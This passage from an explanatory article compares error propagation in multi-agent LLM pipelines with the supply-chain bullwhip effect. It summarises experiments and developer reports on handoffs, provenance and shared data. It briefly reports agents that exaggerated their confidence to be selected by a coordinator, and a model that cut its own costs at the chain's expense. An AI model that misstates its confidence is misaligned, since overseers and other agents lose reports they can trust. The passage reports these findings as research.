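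Factual accuracy, by contrast, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the three-agent chains. To find out why, the researchers matched each claim with the closest claim in the next answer. The next agent corrected an error in 35.2% of the claims, reduced one in 19.4%, left one unchanged in 21.3%, and made one worse in 7.3%. It deleted 11.4% of the claims, and in 3.8% it spoiled or removed something that had been right. Errors therefore shrank about seven times as often as they grew, but the agents also lost correct details. An answer with fewer claims has less room for error but also gives less information, so whether these chains help depends on whether the user is more concerned about errors or missing information.

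The financial pipeline had no comparable way to correct errors, probably because its later agents had nothing to check the figures against. A model trained on thousands of texts about photosynthesis can recognise a false claim about it, but can't be expected to have memorised one line of Boeing's accounts. The analyst's only source for that figure was the researcher.

### Rewriting without the original

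Agents that see only the latest version of a text can't restore what an earlier agent lost. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested how quickly such losses add up. They had language models translate short English texts into another language and back, 100 times in a row, and measured the share of statements in each new version that the original supported.

One of the texts was a news item about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. In the version produced after ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000 because of a falling rock. After 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation. The number 50,000 was still there after 100 rounds, but it had changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a compensation payment.

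In the news articles, the loss was four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. When every round passed through four languages, the original supported only 5.4% of the statements after ten rounds. Ten such rounds contain 50 translations, so this is equivalent to each translation spoiling about 6% of the statements that were still correct. In the terms used earlier, the harm rate is about 6% and the repair rate is zero, so modest losses accumulate until few correct statements remain. The next 90 rounds lowered the share only to 4% because there were so few correct statements left to spoil.

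How quickly texts lose accuracy depends on the agents' temperature setting and instructions. When Mohamed and colleagues had models repeatedly translate texts into French and back at a temperature close to zero, the texts lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. A model that always makes the same choices presumably soon produces a text that the round trip no longer changes. At a temperature of 1, the texts kept losing accuracy throughout. Stricter instructions to preserve every detail also slowed the loss. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, and larger ones might lose less accuracy per step.

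*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) also found that instructions affect accuracy. It repeated an experiment in which 15 agents passed on a message in their own words, but removed the instruction to be accurate. The message then drifted from its original meaning significantly faster. Earlier findings that agents pass on rumours faithfully may therefore be due more to the prompt than to the agents.

Rewriting can also push texts in a particular direction. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tracked the length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity of texts along chains of agents. It found that biases too small to matter in one output can add up, and that texts may drift towards "attractors", states where chains tend to settle.

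Suppose that each agent moves the length of a text a tenth of the way towards 100 words. A text of 300 words shrinks to 280 after one agent and to 170 after ten, while a text of 200 words shrinks to 135 after ten. The difference between the two texts falls from 100 words to 35, so the gain at each step is 0.9, yet the longer text has lost 130 words. A gain below 1 means only that the starting text has less effect on the result as the chain gets longer, which helps if the chain converges on the truth and does harm if it converges on a common misconception.

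### Deferring to the earlier agent

A later agent may adopt an earlier agent's wrong answer even when it has enough evidence to correct it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examined this at a single handoff and found that the later agent's answers shifted towards the particular wrong answer it had received. If the message had merely confused the agent, its mistakes should have been more varied. Someone who reads both outputs could mistake the shared error for independent agreement.

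It isn't clear that more capable models solve this problem. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no errors, whereas small models stayed more independent. It suggests that capable models write more coherent and persuasive explanations, so other agents are more likely to defer to them. But capable models also make fewer errors to begin with, and the Qwen model that found 87.0% of the wrong financial figures was among the largest in that test. A group of large models could therefore produce fewer errors than a group of small ones and still correct a smaller share of them.

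### Predicting how far an error travels

Whether an error reaches the final answer depends on how each agent responds to it and on which agents read that response. Yu and colleagues measured these two factors separately in REPA, the model they used for the predictions mentioned earlier.

They ran each task twice, with and without an inserted error, and kept everything else the same. A language model compared the two versions of every agent's input and output. It scored the differences from 0 to 1 in four categories, namely wrong facts, invented content, unfaithfulness to the sources and irrelevance. From many such pairs, Yu and colleagues estimated two sets of numbers, A and M, for each agent:

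difference in the agent's input = A × differences in the material it receives

difference in the agent's output = M × difference in its input

M extends the agent's gain to four kinds of error. It contains 16 numbers instead of one because one kind of error in the input may lead to another kind in the output, such as a wrong fact leading to invented content.

REPA predicts the effect on the final answer by starting from the inserted error and applying these two steps to each agent in the order they work. In an invented example with a single kind of error, the researcher's notes differ by 0.5 between the two runs. The analyst reads the notes and has a gain of 0.6, so its table differs by 0.3. The writer gives the notes and the table equal weight, so its input differs by 0.4. Its gain is 0.9, so its report differs by 0.36.

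Following each path separately gives the same result. The direct path from the notes to the writer contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225, and the path through the analyst contributes 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.135. A workflow can therefore pass on a large error even if every agent shrinks the error it receives, as long as enough paths lead to the end. For workflows with feedback, REPA treats each round as a new agent, which works if the number of rounds is limited.

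Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three Qwen models and six workflows. They compared it with a regression that predicts the final difference directly from the inserted error and ignores the agents in between:

| Model | Rank correlation, REPA | Rank correlation, direct | Average error, REPA | Average error, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
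| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

REPA is good at ranking conditions by how strongly the final output responds, but it estimates the size of that response poorly, with an average error of more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a further test on ten topics, the average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. The comparison also wasn't fully blind, because the model that scored the differences received some information about the inserted error, along with instructions not to treat it as evidence.

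### One agent misled, or all of them

In the same experiments, an error lowered accuracy much more when all agents received it than when only one did. Yu and colleagues used questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. They put the error either into the material that all agents read or into the input of a single agent. On average over the six workflows, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points in the first condition, depending on the model, and by only about 2 to 4 points in the second.

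This large difference doesn't mean that agents amplify shared errors. When every agent reads the same false statement, none needs to pass it on. The agents also lose their means of correction, because their agreement is no longer evidence of who is right. When only one agent reads the false statement, the others still have the correct version.

A mistake in the bus researcher's notes is an error in one agent's output, but every later agent depends on those notes. So the larger loss is probably the better guide to such a pipeline.

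The harm from a false statement also depended on the structure of the workflow. With the 14B model, a false statement in the shared material lowered accuracy from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents exchange messages with many others, and from 34% to 28% in a workflow with feedback. The larger 122B model was the most accurate without errors, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points across the six workflows when all agents read the false statement. This may be partly because it had more correct answers to lose.

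*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) made individual agents faulty on purpose, either by rewriting their instructions or by inserting errors into their messages. Accuracy fell by 23.7 points when the agents worked in a line, 10.5 when they worked as equals, and 5.5 when a higher-level agent supervised the others. According to the paper, supervised teams did best because the supervisor saw several answers to the same subtask and could notice one that differed. An agent in a line sees only one answer. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old, but the advantage of comparing several answers doesn't depend on the model.

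### What Google's error amplification factors measure

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google and MIT report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents under a coordinator. They tested nine models on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and programming, and gave single agents and groups the same computing budget.

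The figure of 17.2 is easy to misread. It estimates how much extra computational work results from failures of coordination, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. It doesn't compare the size of an error before and after a handoff, nor does it count wrong answers. The success rates in the same paper give a much less dramatic picture. The last column divides each group's failure rate by that of a single agent:

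| Arrangement | Reported factor | Tasks solved | Relative failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Discussion among equals | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator and discussion | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

Independent agents failed 18% more often than a single agent, not 17 times as often. Kim and colleagues define this ratio of failure rates and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3, somewhat higher than their average success rates imply. They also found that the reported factor of 17 had no significant effect on success once they accounted for their other measures.

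The independent agents also never read one another's work, and the software joined their answers without comparing them. A mistake by one agent could end up in the final answer, but it couldn't grow from agent to agent because there were no handoffs. The 17.2 figure therefore doesn't measure how much errors grow along a chain.

The type of task made a bigger difference than the arrangement. In financial analysis, where agents could research filings, news and operations separately, groups with a coordinator failed 0.57 times as often as a single agent. In a planning game set in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, the groups failed 1.66 times as often. This doesn't prove that errors grew along the steps, because the work of coordinating may also have contributed to the failures. In one planning task, a coordinator assigned three agents to look up a recipe, check the inventory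 and craft the item, although a single agent could do all of this in three moves. The agents used much of their limited budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues come closest to measuring error growth with a category they call numerical drift, in which rounding and conversion mistakes add up until a result is more than 5% off. The rate was 20.9% to 24.1% at baseline. It fell to 18.3% with a coordinator or with discussion, but rose to 26.4% when agents had both. More communication evidently gives agents more chances to either correct or garble a number.

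### When errors grow and when agents correct them

The experiments differ too much for a precise comparison, but access to a second source of information explains much of the variation in their results. Errors tended to shrink when later agents could draw on their own knowledge of the topic, a correct copy of the task material, or several answers to the same question. Errors persisted or accumulated when each agent had only the previous agent's text. A second source does not always correct errors, because agents sometimes prefer an earlier agent's answer to their own evidence.

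An error grows in size only if some step magnifies it, such as the growth-rate calculation from Boeing's costs or the bus forecast. None of these studies measured how often such steps occur or how much they magnify errors. They counted false statements, scored differences between texts or recorded wrong final answers. An experimenter could measure both in the financial pipeline by inserting errors of 5%, 10% and 20% into its figures and comparing the resulting errors in every figure that depends on the altered ones.

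Much of the evidence also comes from errors that the experimenters inserted. Inserting errors is the only way to know exactly what is wrong and to compare the same run with and without the error, but it doesn't show how often agents make mistakes by themselves. Every run of the financial pipeline had two or three wrong figures, and every change to an amount was at least 15%.

Inserted errors may also be easier to correct than natural ones. An arbitrary change to a number can clash with other figures in the same text, and the agents would probably not have made that mistake themselves. When an agent makes a natural mistake, a later agent that runs on the same model is more likely to share it and therefore miss it. The agents in *Hallucination Cascade* corrected many natural errors, but they ran on three models from three companies. A pipeline that runs one model in every role, as the financial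 pipeline did, might correct fewer.

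## Sharing demand information along a supply chain

The later agents in the bus pipeline could have caught the wrong ridership figure if they had read the researcher's sources. The equivalent source in a supply chain is the record of what customers buy, which normally only the retailer sees. Sharing that record with every stage is one of the most common proposals for reducing the bullwhip effect. Sharing it does reduce the effect, but a good deal of amplification remains, and some kinds of shared data have made AI agents order more erratically.

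### What sharing can and cannot remove

When customers of the beer game retailer switched from four cases a week to eight, the retailer ordered 24 cases, 16 of them to reach its new target. Suppose the other three players have the same lead time and the same targets, receive orders at once, and take whatever demand they see to be permanent:

| Player | Order if it sees only incoming orders | Order if it sees customer demand |
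|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 24 | 24 |
| Wholesaler | 104 | 40 |
| Distributor | 504 | 56 |
| Factory | 2,504 | 72 |

In the middle column, the wholesaler assumes weekly demand is now 24 cases, so it raises its target from 28 to 108 and orders 80 cases on top of the 24. No real player would order that many, but the mistake is natural. In the right-hand column, the wholesaler knows that only eight of the 24 cases will recur, so it orders only 16 on top of the 24.

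Sharing demand information keeps the players from misreading demand, but they still have to restock. In the right-hand column, the factory has to make 72 cases in a week when customers want eight, because each of the four players needs 16 more cases than before and all of them come from the factory.

The same is true when demand varies at random around a constant average. Chen and colleagues extended their model of the forecasting retailer to longer chains in which every stage follows an order-up-to policy. If all stages see customer demand, they all use the same moving average. Each stage then orders what its customer ordered, plus its own lead time multiplied by the change in that average. These additions accumulate, so the factory orders like a single retailer whose lead time is the sum of all the lead times in the chain. If S is the sum of the lead times up to a given stage and p the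 number of periods in the average, that stage's bullwhip ratio relative to customer demand is

1 + 2S/p + 2S²/p²

If each stage sees only the orders it receives, the ratios of the single stages multiply instead. Simchi-Levi gives the product as a lower bound. With a lead time of L = 2 at every stage and p = 4, the ratios are:

| Stage | Incoming orders only, lower bound | Incoming orders only, exact | Shared customer demand |
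|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Wholesaler | 6.3 | 7.4 | 5 |
| Distributor | 15.6 | 24.1 | 8.5 |
| Factory | 39.1 | 83.1 | 13 |

Without sharing, the exact ratios are higher than the bound, as in the earlier example with two stages, and the factory's is 83 rather than 39. Sharing therefore helps more than the bound suggests, but the factory's orders still vary 13 times as much as customer demand. The chain would have to average over 16 periods instead of four, as well as sharing demand information, to bring the factory's ratio down to the retailer's 2.5.

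The retailer's ratio is 2.5 with or without sharing because the retailer already sees customer demand. Stages further from the customer gain more from sharing.

Other causes of the bullwhip effect persist as well. A shop that orders by the truckload will still do so when its supplier can see its sales. Stages with the same data may also forecast and order differently, which can add variation that the model leaves out.

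### What the information is worth

Steadier orders save money only if erratic ones were expensive, and estimates of the savings differ widely. *The Value of Information Sharing in a Two-Level Supply Chain* (Lee, So and Tang, 2000) models a manufacturer and a retailer whose demand in each period depends on demand in the period before. In this model, the manufacturer can gain a lot from seeing the retailer's sales, especially if demand depends strongly on the previous period's.

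In *Supply Chain Inventory Management and the Value of Shared Information*, Cachon and Fisher (2000) found a much smaller benefit. In their model, one supplier serves several identical retailers that order in batches, and everyone knows the distribution of demand. The supplier therefore learns nothing about average demand from shared data, only how much stock each retailer has left. Sharing the data lowered supply chain costs by 2.2% on average and by 12.1% at most. Cutting lead times nearly in half saved 21%, and halving the batches saved 22%. Sharing saved little partly because a retailer's stock matters most to the supplier when it is nearly gone, and at that point the retailer is about to order anyway.

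In *Information Sharing in a Supply Chain*, Raghunathan (2001) objected to the first of these results. Lee, So and Tang had assumed that a manufacturer without shared data makes little use of the retailer's earlier orders. Raghunathan showed that sharing adds almost nothing if the manufacturer uses the whole order history and knows how demand behaves.

The retailer with L = 4 and p = 4 shows how this can work. After one busy week, its orders were 12, 4, 4, 4 and 0 cases. This retailer always orders twice the latest demand minus the demand of four weeks earlier, so a wholesaler who knows the rule can reverse it:

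latest demand = (order + demand four weeks earlier) / 2

This gives (12 + 4)/2, or eight cases, for week 5 and (0 + 8)/2, or four, for week 9. Both are correct, although nobody told the wholesaler what customers had bought. The wholesaler can guess the demand for the first four weeks, because any error in its guess halves every four weeks.

However, the calculation works only if the retailer follows a fixed rule that the wholesaler knows. If the retailer rounds its orders up to full trucks or orders nothing because it has too much stock, many different demand figures fit the same order. Past orders also don't show a promotion planned for next month. An AI agent adds its own variation to its orders, which the supplier can't separate from changes in demand. Sharing demand information should therefore be more useful when the customer is a language model than when it is a program with a fixed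 rule.

### Vendor-managed inventory and truthful reports

Companies can go further and let the supplier decide how much to deliver. Under this arrangement, called vendor-managed inventory, the retailer sends its sales and stock figures and the supplier keeps the stock within agreed limits. Procter & Gamble, for example, has managed Walmart's diaper stock this way.

Putting a supplier in charge of the retailer's stock doesn't automatically make orders steadier than sharing demand information does. Chen and colleagues also modeled a chain in which each stage sets a target for all the stock from its own warehouse down to the shop, much as such a supplier would. The variance of orders was exactly the same as when the stages shared demand information and set separate targets.

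When the supplier decides what to deliver and when, it can combine deliveries to several shops in one truck and move a delivery forward or back by a few days. It also doesn't have to wait for an order, which shortens the lead time. If every stage in the example could cut its lead time from two periods to one, the factory's ratio would fall from 13 to 5. And the retailer can't inflate its orders when supply is short, because it no longer places any. But if the retailer pays on delivery, the supplier is tempted to send more than the retailer needs. Some contracts avoid this by having the supplier own the goods until they are sold.

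Sharing demand information works only if the information is true. Sales records are fairly easy to trust because the shop's tills can send them automatically. Forecasts are harder to trust because nobody can check them until later. Suppose a phone maker expects to need 100,000 screens but asks its supplier to prepare for 130,000. The phone maker benefits from the extra capacity if sales are high, but the supplier bears the cost if they aren't. The phone maker therefore has a reason to exaggerate its forecasts, which gives the supplier a reason to ignore them.

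Özer, Zheng and Chen (2011) found that the forecasts buyers report to suppliers carry some information, although the simplest theory predicts they should carry none. In their experiment with people, buyers with higher private forecasts reported higher numbers, and suppliers who received higher numbers built more capacity. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 11 language models. All 11 reported higher numbers when their forecasts were higher, and all but the smallest Llama model built more capacity when given higher numbers.

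A correlation of this kind can exist even when buyers systematically exaggerate. If every buyer adds 30% to its forecast, reports correlate perfectly with forecasts, but a supplier who takes them literally builds 30% too much. A supplier who knows about the exaggeration can divide by 1.3, so a constant exaggeration does less damage than one that changes with the buyer's situation.

Retailers may also hesitate to share because they gain less from it than suppliers do. Croson and Donohue report that the supplier saves more than the retailers in four theoretical studies, including those of Lee, So and Tang and of Cachon and Fisher. A retailer that also worries about its sales data reaching competitors may want a lower price in return for sharing.

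### Letting players see one another's stock

Croson and Donohue tested the sharing of stock data in their beer game with known demand, where sharing customers' purchases would have added little. Eleven new teams of students played the same game with the same sequence of demand, but a bar chart on each screen showed the current stock or backlog of all four players.

Orders varied significantly less than in the first experiment (p = 0.028). The supplier's orders still varied more than its customer's in 69% of neighbouring pairs, down from 82%. The improvement was significant for distributors and factories taken together (p = 0.043) but not for retailers and wholesalers (p = 0.11).

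The chart did not remind players of the beer they had on order. Croson and Donohue had hoped it would, because it showed when a supplier had run out and would deliver late. Players ordered 0.03 fewer cases for each case already on order, the same as before, and 42 of the 44 gave beer on order less weight than stock. Croson and Donohue concluded that the chart helped instead by letting distributors and factories see a customer's shortage before the order arrived. A factory that has watched the distributor's stock run down is less likely to interpret the next large order as a lasting rise in demand.

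They therefore suggest that companies start by showing the retailer's stock to the factory, rather than the factory's stock to the retailer. That is plausible, but all players saw all four bars, so the experiment can't show which bars mattered.

### Language models with shared data

Jiang and colleagues gave their language models the same kind of information, the stock and backlog of every stage. The table shows the median variance of orders, along with two groups of people from a replication of the human experiment:

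| Players | Without sharing | With sharing | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 | −41% | below 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 | −23% | 0.042 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 | −10% | 0.044 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 | −14% | 0.018 |
| People, first group | 20.5 | 17.6 | −14% | 0.221 |
| People, second group | 30.9 | 19.8 | −36% | 0.048 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models use shared information more consistently than people, because the reduction was significant for all four models but for only one of the two human groups. The sizes of the reductions support this less clearly, since the other human group improved more than three of the four models. People's orders varied far more from team to team, which makes any effect harder to detect.

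Like Croson and Donohue's students, the models still gave the supply line too little weight. But sharing stopped a single reasoning model placed further up the chain from lowering its own costs while raising those of the chain, as it had done without shared data. The chain's costs were lowest when all four agents were reasoning models with shared data. Jiang and colleagues say that sharing aligned the agents' incentives with the common goal, but the agents still had instructions to minimise their own costs. More likely, a capable agent that can see the whole chain overreacts less, which happens to help its neighbours too.

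Long and colleagues shared customer demand instead of stock. They added a fifth agent, the orchestrator, which saw the whole chain and passed on selected data but made no decisions. In one version, it told the other agents what customers had bought that week. In another, it gave them five weeks of demand history with an analysis of how volatile demand had been. These are the average costs of the chain in a 20-week game, in which student teams averaged 3,207:

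| Model | No sharing | Current demand | History and analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 (−38%) | 2,171 (−69%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 (−18%) | worse than current demand |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 | 1,559 (−25%) | worse than current demand |
| Small Qwen model | 728 | 678 (−7%) | worse than current demand |

The entries without numbers are based on the paper's general statement about its more advanced models, for which it gives no figures. The reduction for the Qwen model could be due to chance. If its costs varied between runs as much as they did in the 25-week game, the difference between two averages of 30 runs would have a standard error of about 6.5%. The reduction for GPT-4o mini is much too large to be due to chance. With the history and the analysis, this older model did about as well as GPT-5 mini did with no shared data.

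Long and colleagues say that sharing, like smoothing, mainly reduces the variation that comes from customers. But in their mathematical model, sharing demand lowers the factory's decision-driven variance from at least 47.7 to 8, as much as a very smooth forecast does, because one agent's random extra case no longer changes anyone's forecast. Sharing can therefore stop agents from magnifying one another's inconsistency, although it can't make any of them more consistent.

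### Sharing between neighbours only

Few companies would share their demand information with an entire supply chain. In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether sharing between only two neighbouring stages helps. They ran chains of DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 8B with no sharing, full sharing, and sharing within each of the three neighbouring pairs. Every form of sharing significantly reduced the variance of orders, and they describe the benefit of partial sharing as comparable to that of full sharing.

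This is surprising given the forecasting model. If one supplier in the four-stage example forecasts from the demand its customer sees, and the others continue as before, the factory's ratio falls from 83 to 52, no matter which pair shares. Full sharing lowers it to 13, so sharing between one pair achieves less than half of the possible reduction.

The language models may have come closer because there was less to gain. In the similar games above, their orders typically varied two or three times as much as customer demand, not 83 times. The paper also does not report effect sizes, and a difference too small to detect in 32 games per condition may still exist. The result is good evidence that two companies can benefit without waiting for the rest of the chain, but weaker evidence that they would gain nothing by including the others.

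### Why more information can hurt

Sharing stock data didn't help in every experiment. Long and colleagues report that showing agents one another's stock and goods on order brought little benefit and often made the bullwhip effect worse, though they give no figures. In Zhang and colleagues' replication of Croson and Donohue's experiment, the result varied by model. In an appendix, they report that Llama 3.3 70B, like GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, ordered more steadily with shared data (p = 0.0042 for Llama). But Qwen 2.5 32B ordered less steadily. If each Qwen agent with the data is paired with each one without it, the agent with the data has more variable orders in about 75% of the pairs.

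In the experiment on partial sharing, the same Qwen model became steadier with shared data, so the choice of model can't explain the difference. The two experiments also differed in length and in the agents' goals, and only one routinely prompted the agents to reason step by step.

The kind of stock data may matter too. Croson and Donohue's chart showed stock and backlog, as did the data that helped Jiang and colleagues' agents. Zhang and colleagues showed a single figure that combined stock with goods on order. In theory the combined figure is better, because a customer that follows an order-up-to policy bases its orders on this total. But a customer that neglects its supply line bases its orders on stock alone. If it has two cases in stock and 30 on order, the supplier sees a total of 32 and has reason to expect no order, but then receives a large one. The supplier may be more surprised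 than if it had seen no data. No experiment has compared the two kinds of data directly.

The direction in which data travels also matters. A supplier who sees that a customer's stock is low knows that an order will probably come, but customers who see that their supplier's stock is low have a reason to order early, as the Chinese supermarkets did when their distribution centre ran low. Warnings can also lead to early orders when every stage receives them and adds its own buffer, as happened with the typhoon.

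The disappointing results with demand history may have a simpler cause. In Long and colleagues' game, customer demand rises from four cases a week to eight in week 5 and stays there, so the latest figure is a perfect forecast from then on. A five-week average is only 4.8 in week 5 and doesn't reach eight until week 9. During those weeks, an agent analysing the same data would also find demand volatile, which is a reason to hold more stock. Even a capable agent that relied on the history would do worse than one that copied the latest figure.

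If customers instead bought a random number of cases between 0 and 8 each week, the latest figure would be mostly noise. An agent that treated it as a forecast would behave like a retailer that uses a one-week average. With L = 2, that retailer has a bullwhip ratio of 13 on its own, compared with 2.5 for a four-week average and 2.1 for a five-week average. The advice of Long and colleagues to give capable models less information may therefore apply only when demand changes once and then stays constant.

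## Giving later agents the sources, and checking at each handoff

In a supply chain, sharing demand information means sending every stage one number a week. But the researcher in the bus pipeline works from documents that may run to hundreds of pages, and a researcher would be of little use if every agent reread them all. Developers therefore have to decide what to give later agents besides the previous agent's summary. The main options are the original request, the source documents, a record of where each statement came from (its provenance) and how uncertain each statement is.

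Provenance would have let the reviewer catch the wrong ridership figure quickly, by checking it against page 14 of the annual report it came from. A note that the analyst used the figure in the forecast would also have shown the reviewer what to recalculate. Giving later agents the original request protects against a different mistake. If the city had asked only about weekday buses and the researcher's notes left that out, agents who saw only the notes could do their jobs perfectly and still produce a report that answers the wrong question.

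Uncertainty tells a later agent how much weight to give a figure. Suppose the researcher finds a full count of 42 million trips with a standard error of 1 million, and a passenger survey that puts the number at 52 million with a standard error of 5 million. The usual way to combine them weights each figure by one over its variance:

(42/1² + 52/5²) / (1/1² + 1/5²) = 42.4 million

If the notes leave out the standard errors, the analyst may simply average the two figures and get 47 million. An agent's statement of confidence is less reliable than a standard error from a source. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, agents exaggerated their confidence when that helped them get selected by a coordinator.

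With access to the sources, fewer errors reach the analyst's formula, but the formula would still roughly double any error in this year's ridership.

### What two developers report

The first principle of a June 2025 essay by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, is to share "full agent traces, not just individual messages" (quoted in *Context Engineering*, 2025). A trace is the complete record of an agent's work, including the files it opened and the answers it received. According to the summary in *Cognition / Devin*, an agent that gets only a message about its subtask doesn't know the decisions behind it and may misread the task.

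In *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Walden Yan describes a main agent that splits the job of copying the game Flappy Bird between two others. One builds a background that looks like a Mario game, and the other draws a bird that fits neither game. Showing both agents the full request would help, but agents that work at the same time still can't see each other's choices. Yan therefore prefers agents that work one after another, each with access to the whole history. On long tasks, the history becomes too long for a model to read, so Cognition trained a separate model to summarize it. This again creates the risk that a summary will omit a detail that matters later.

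At almost the same time, Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* described a system built on summaries. A lead agent sends out subagents to search different aspects of a question in parallel, then writes a report from their summaries. Another agent then goes through the finished report and the original source documents and attaches a source to each claim, as The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* explains.

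The two companies disagreed less than it seems, because they were building different things. Pieces of code have to fit together, while separate searches mostly don't. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* notes that multi-agent systems are less effective for tightly connected work such as coding, and that they use about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

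By April 2026, their advice had moved closer together. Cognition now says that "a narrower class works", in which several agents contribute ideas but only one makes changes. It still recommends sharing as much context as possible, but ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes one exception. The agent that reviews Devin's code deliberately receives none of the history behind it. It sees the changes and looks up whatever else it needs in the code.

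Cognition gives two main reasons for this. Models make worse decisions when their context is long, and after hours of work the coding agent's context is full of abandoned attempts. A reviewer that hasn't seen the user's instructions can also question them, for example if the user asked for something insecure. The coding agent, which knows the instructions, then decides which of the reviewer's objections to act on. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes, 58% of them severe. These figures show that the reviews are useful, but not that a reviewer with the full history would have found fewer bugs.

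Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* also recommends a reviewer that hasn't seen the main agent's history, because it doesn't inherit that agent's assumptions. The guide advises keeping steps that depend on one another in a single session. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that when findings pass through a lead agent several times, details are "often lost or summarized away". One alternative it describes is a shared store that all agents can read and write directly, though agents may then duplicate work or keep responding to one another's entries without making progress.

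### Full histories, summaries and structured records

When agents share full histories, the number of tokens they read grows quickly with the length of the chain. Suppose each agent produces 50,000 tokens and reads everything that earlier agents produced. In a chain of four, the agents read 50,000 + 100,000 + 150,000 = 300,000 tokens of history. In a chain of ten, they read 2.25 million, including 450,000 read by the last agent. If each agent instead gave all later agents a 1,500-token summary, the ten agents would read 67,500 tokens. *Anthropic Context Engineering* gives 1,000 to 2,000 tokens as the typical length of a subagent's summary.

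A structured record, which passes on selected items in a fixed format, is a compromise between the two. Barrak compared pipelines with and without structured handoffs, using eight combinations of models on three sets of questions. Accuracy rose in 17 of the 24 comparisons, fell in five and stayed the same in two. The average gain was 17.3 percentage points on the programming questions in PythonIO, 4.4 on AGIEval, and 1.6 on LogiQA, a test of formal logic.

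The PythonIO results show what can go wrong without a structured handoff:

| Planner, executor, critic | Critic's model working alone | Simple handoffs | Structured handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Gemini, GPT-4o | 69% | 72% | 98% |
| Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o | 69% | 72% | 99% |
| GPT-4o in all roles | 69% | 73% | 89% |
| Claude, GPT-4o, Claude | 54% | 64% | 97% |
| Gemini in all roles | 99% | 99% | 99% |

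Gemini got 99% right alone, but when GPT-4o answered last, after two Gemini agents, accuracy was only 72%, close to what GPT-4o achieved alone. GPT-4o apparently discarded many correct answers. In the simple pipelines, each agent received only the question and the current answer as a single letter, so it had little basis for choosing that answer over its own.

With structured handoffs, the same three agents reached 98%. Better instructions probably explain part of the improvement, because they also helped when GPT-4o filled every role. But the all-GPT-4o setup reached only 89%, so some of the nine-point difference must come from keeping Gemini's answers.

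The comparison still can't show that the format itself helps, because the critic in the structured pipelines saw both the planner's and the executor's answers, and two answers that agree are better evidence than one. A cleaner test would give the same agent the same material in different formats, such as a full history, a summary or a structured record, with identical instructions.

### Giving the evidence to one agent

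Sources can be given to only some of the agents. Yu and colleagues tested this with the workflows and Wikipedia questions from their work on error propagation. For each question, a search program selected relevant passages. They compared giving the same passages to no agent, to the agents at the start of the workflow, to every agent, and to a single agent chosen with the help of REPA, their model of how errors spread.

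Giving the passages to the chosen agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over giving no passages, and used 16% more tokens. This was 55% to 60% of the tokens needed to give the passages to every agent, which implies that sharing them with every agent roughly doubled the tokens used with no passages. Compared with sharing them with every agent, giving them only to the chosen agent lowered accuracy by 2 points with the 9B model and by more with the 14B model, but raised it by 4 points with the 122B model.

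The chosen agent also made better use of the passages than the agents at the start, with all three models and at a lower cost. So it evidently matters where in the chain the evidence goes, and in pipelines like the one for the bus report, only the first agent sees any sources. But no version gave the passages to one agent picked at random, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from REPA's choice. The questions also contained no inserted errors, so the experiment shows that evidence improves answers, but not that it stops a false statement from spreading.

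In another test, Yu and colleagues used REPA to decide which agent to repair. They disabled agents by instructing them to return a placeholder instead of doing their job, and then allowed the original instructions back for one agent only. The obvious choice is the agent whose output has got worse the most, but a writer who receives no table from the analyst will also produce nothing useful. REPA therefore subtracts the part of the decline that earlier agents explain:

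unexplained decline = agent's decline − weight × earlier agent's decline

Suppose the analyst and the writer both fail completely, so each has a decline of 1, and the weight between them, estimated from past runs, is 0.9. The analyst's decline then explains 0.9 of the writer's, leaving only 0.1 unexplained. The researcher before the analyst worked normally, so the analyst's full decline of 1 is unexplained, and REPA repairs the analyst.

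Accuracy was 17% with the disabled agents, 31% after the repair that REPA chose, and 32% in the healthy workflow. In a separate test, REPA identified the disabled agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the largest decline. These faults were easy to see because a placeholder stands out far more than one wrong digit. REPA also needs a healthy run of the same question for comparison.

### Checks at every handoff

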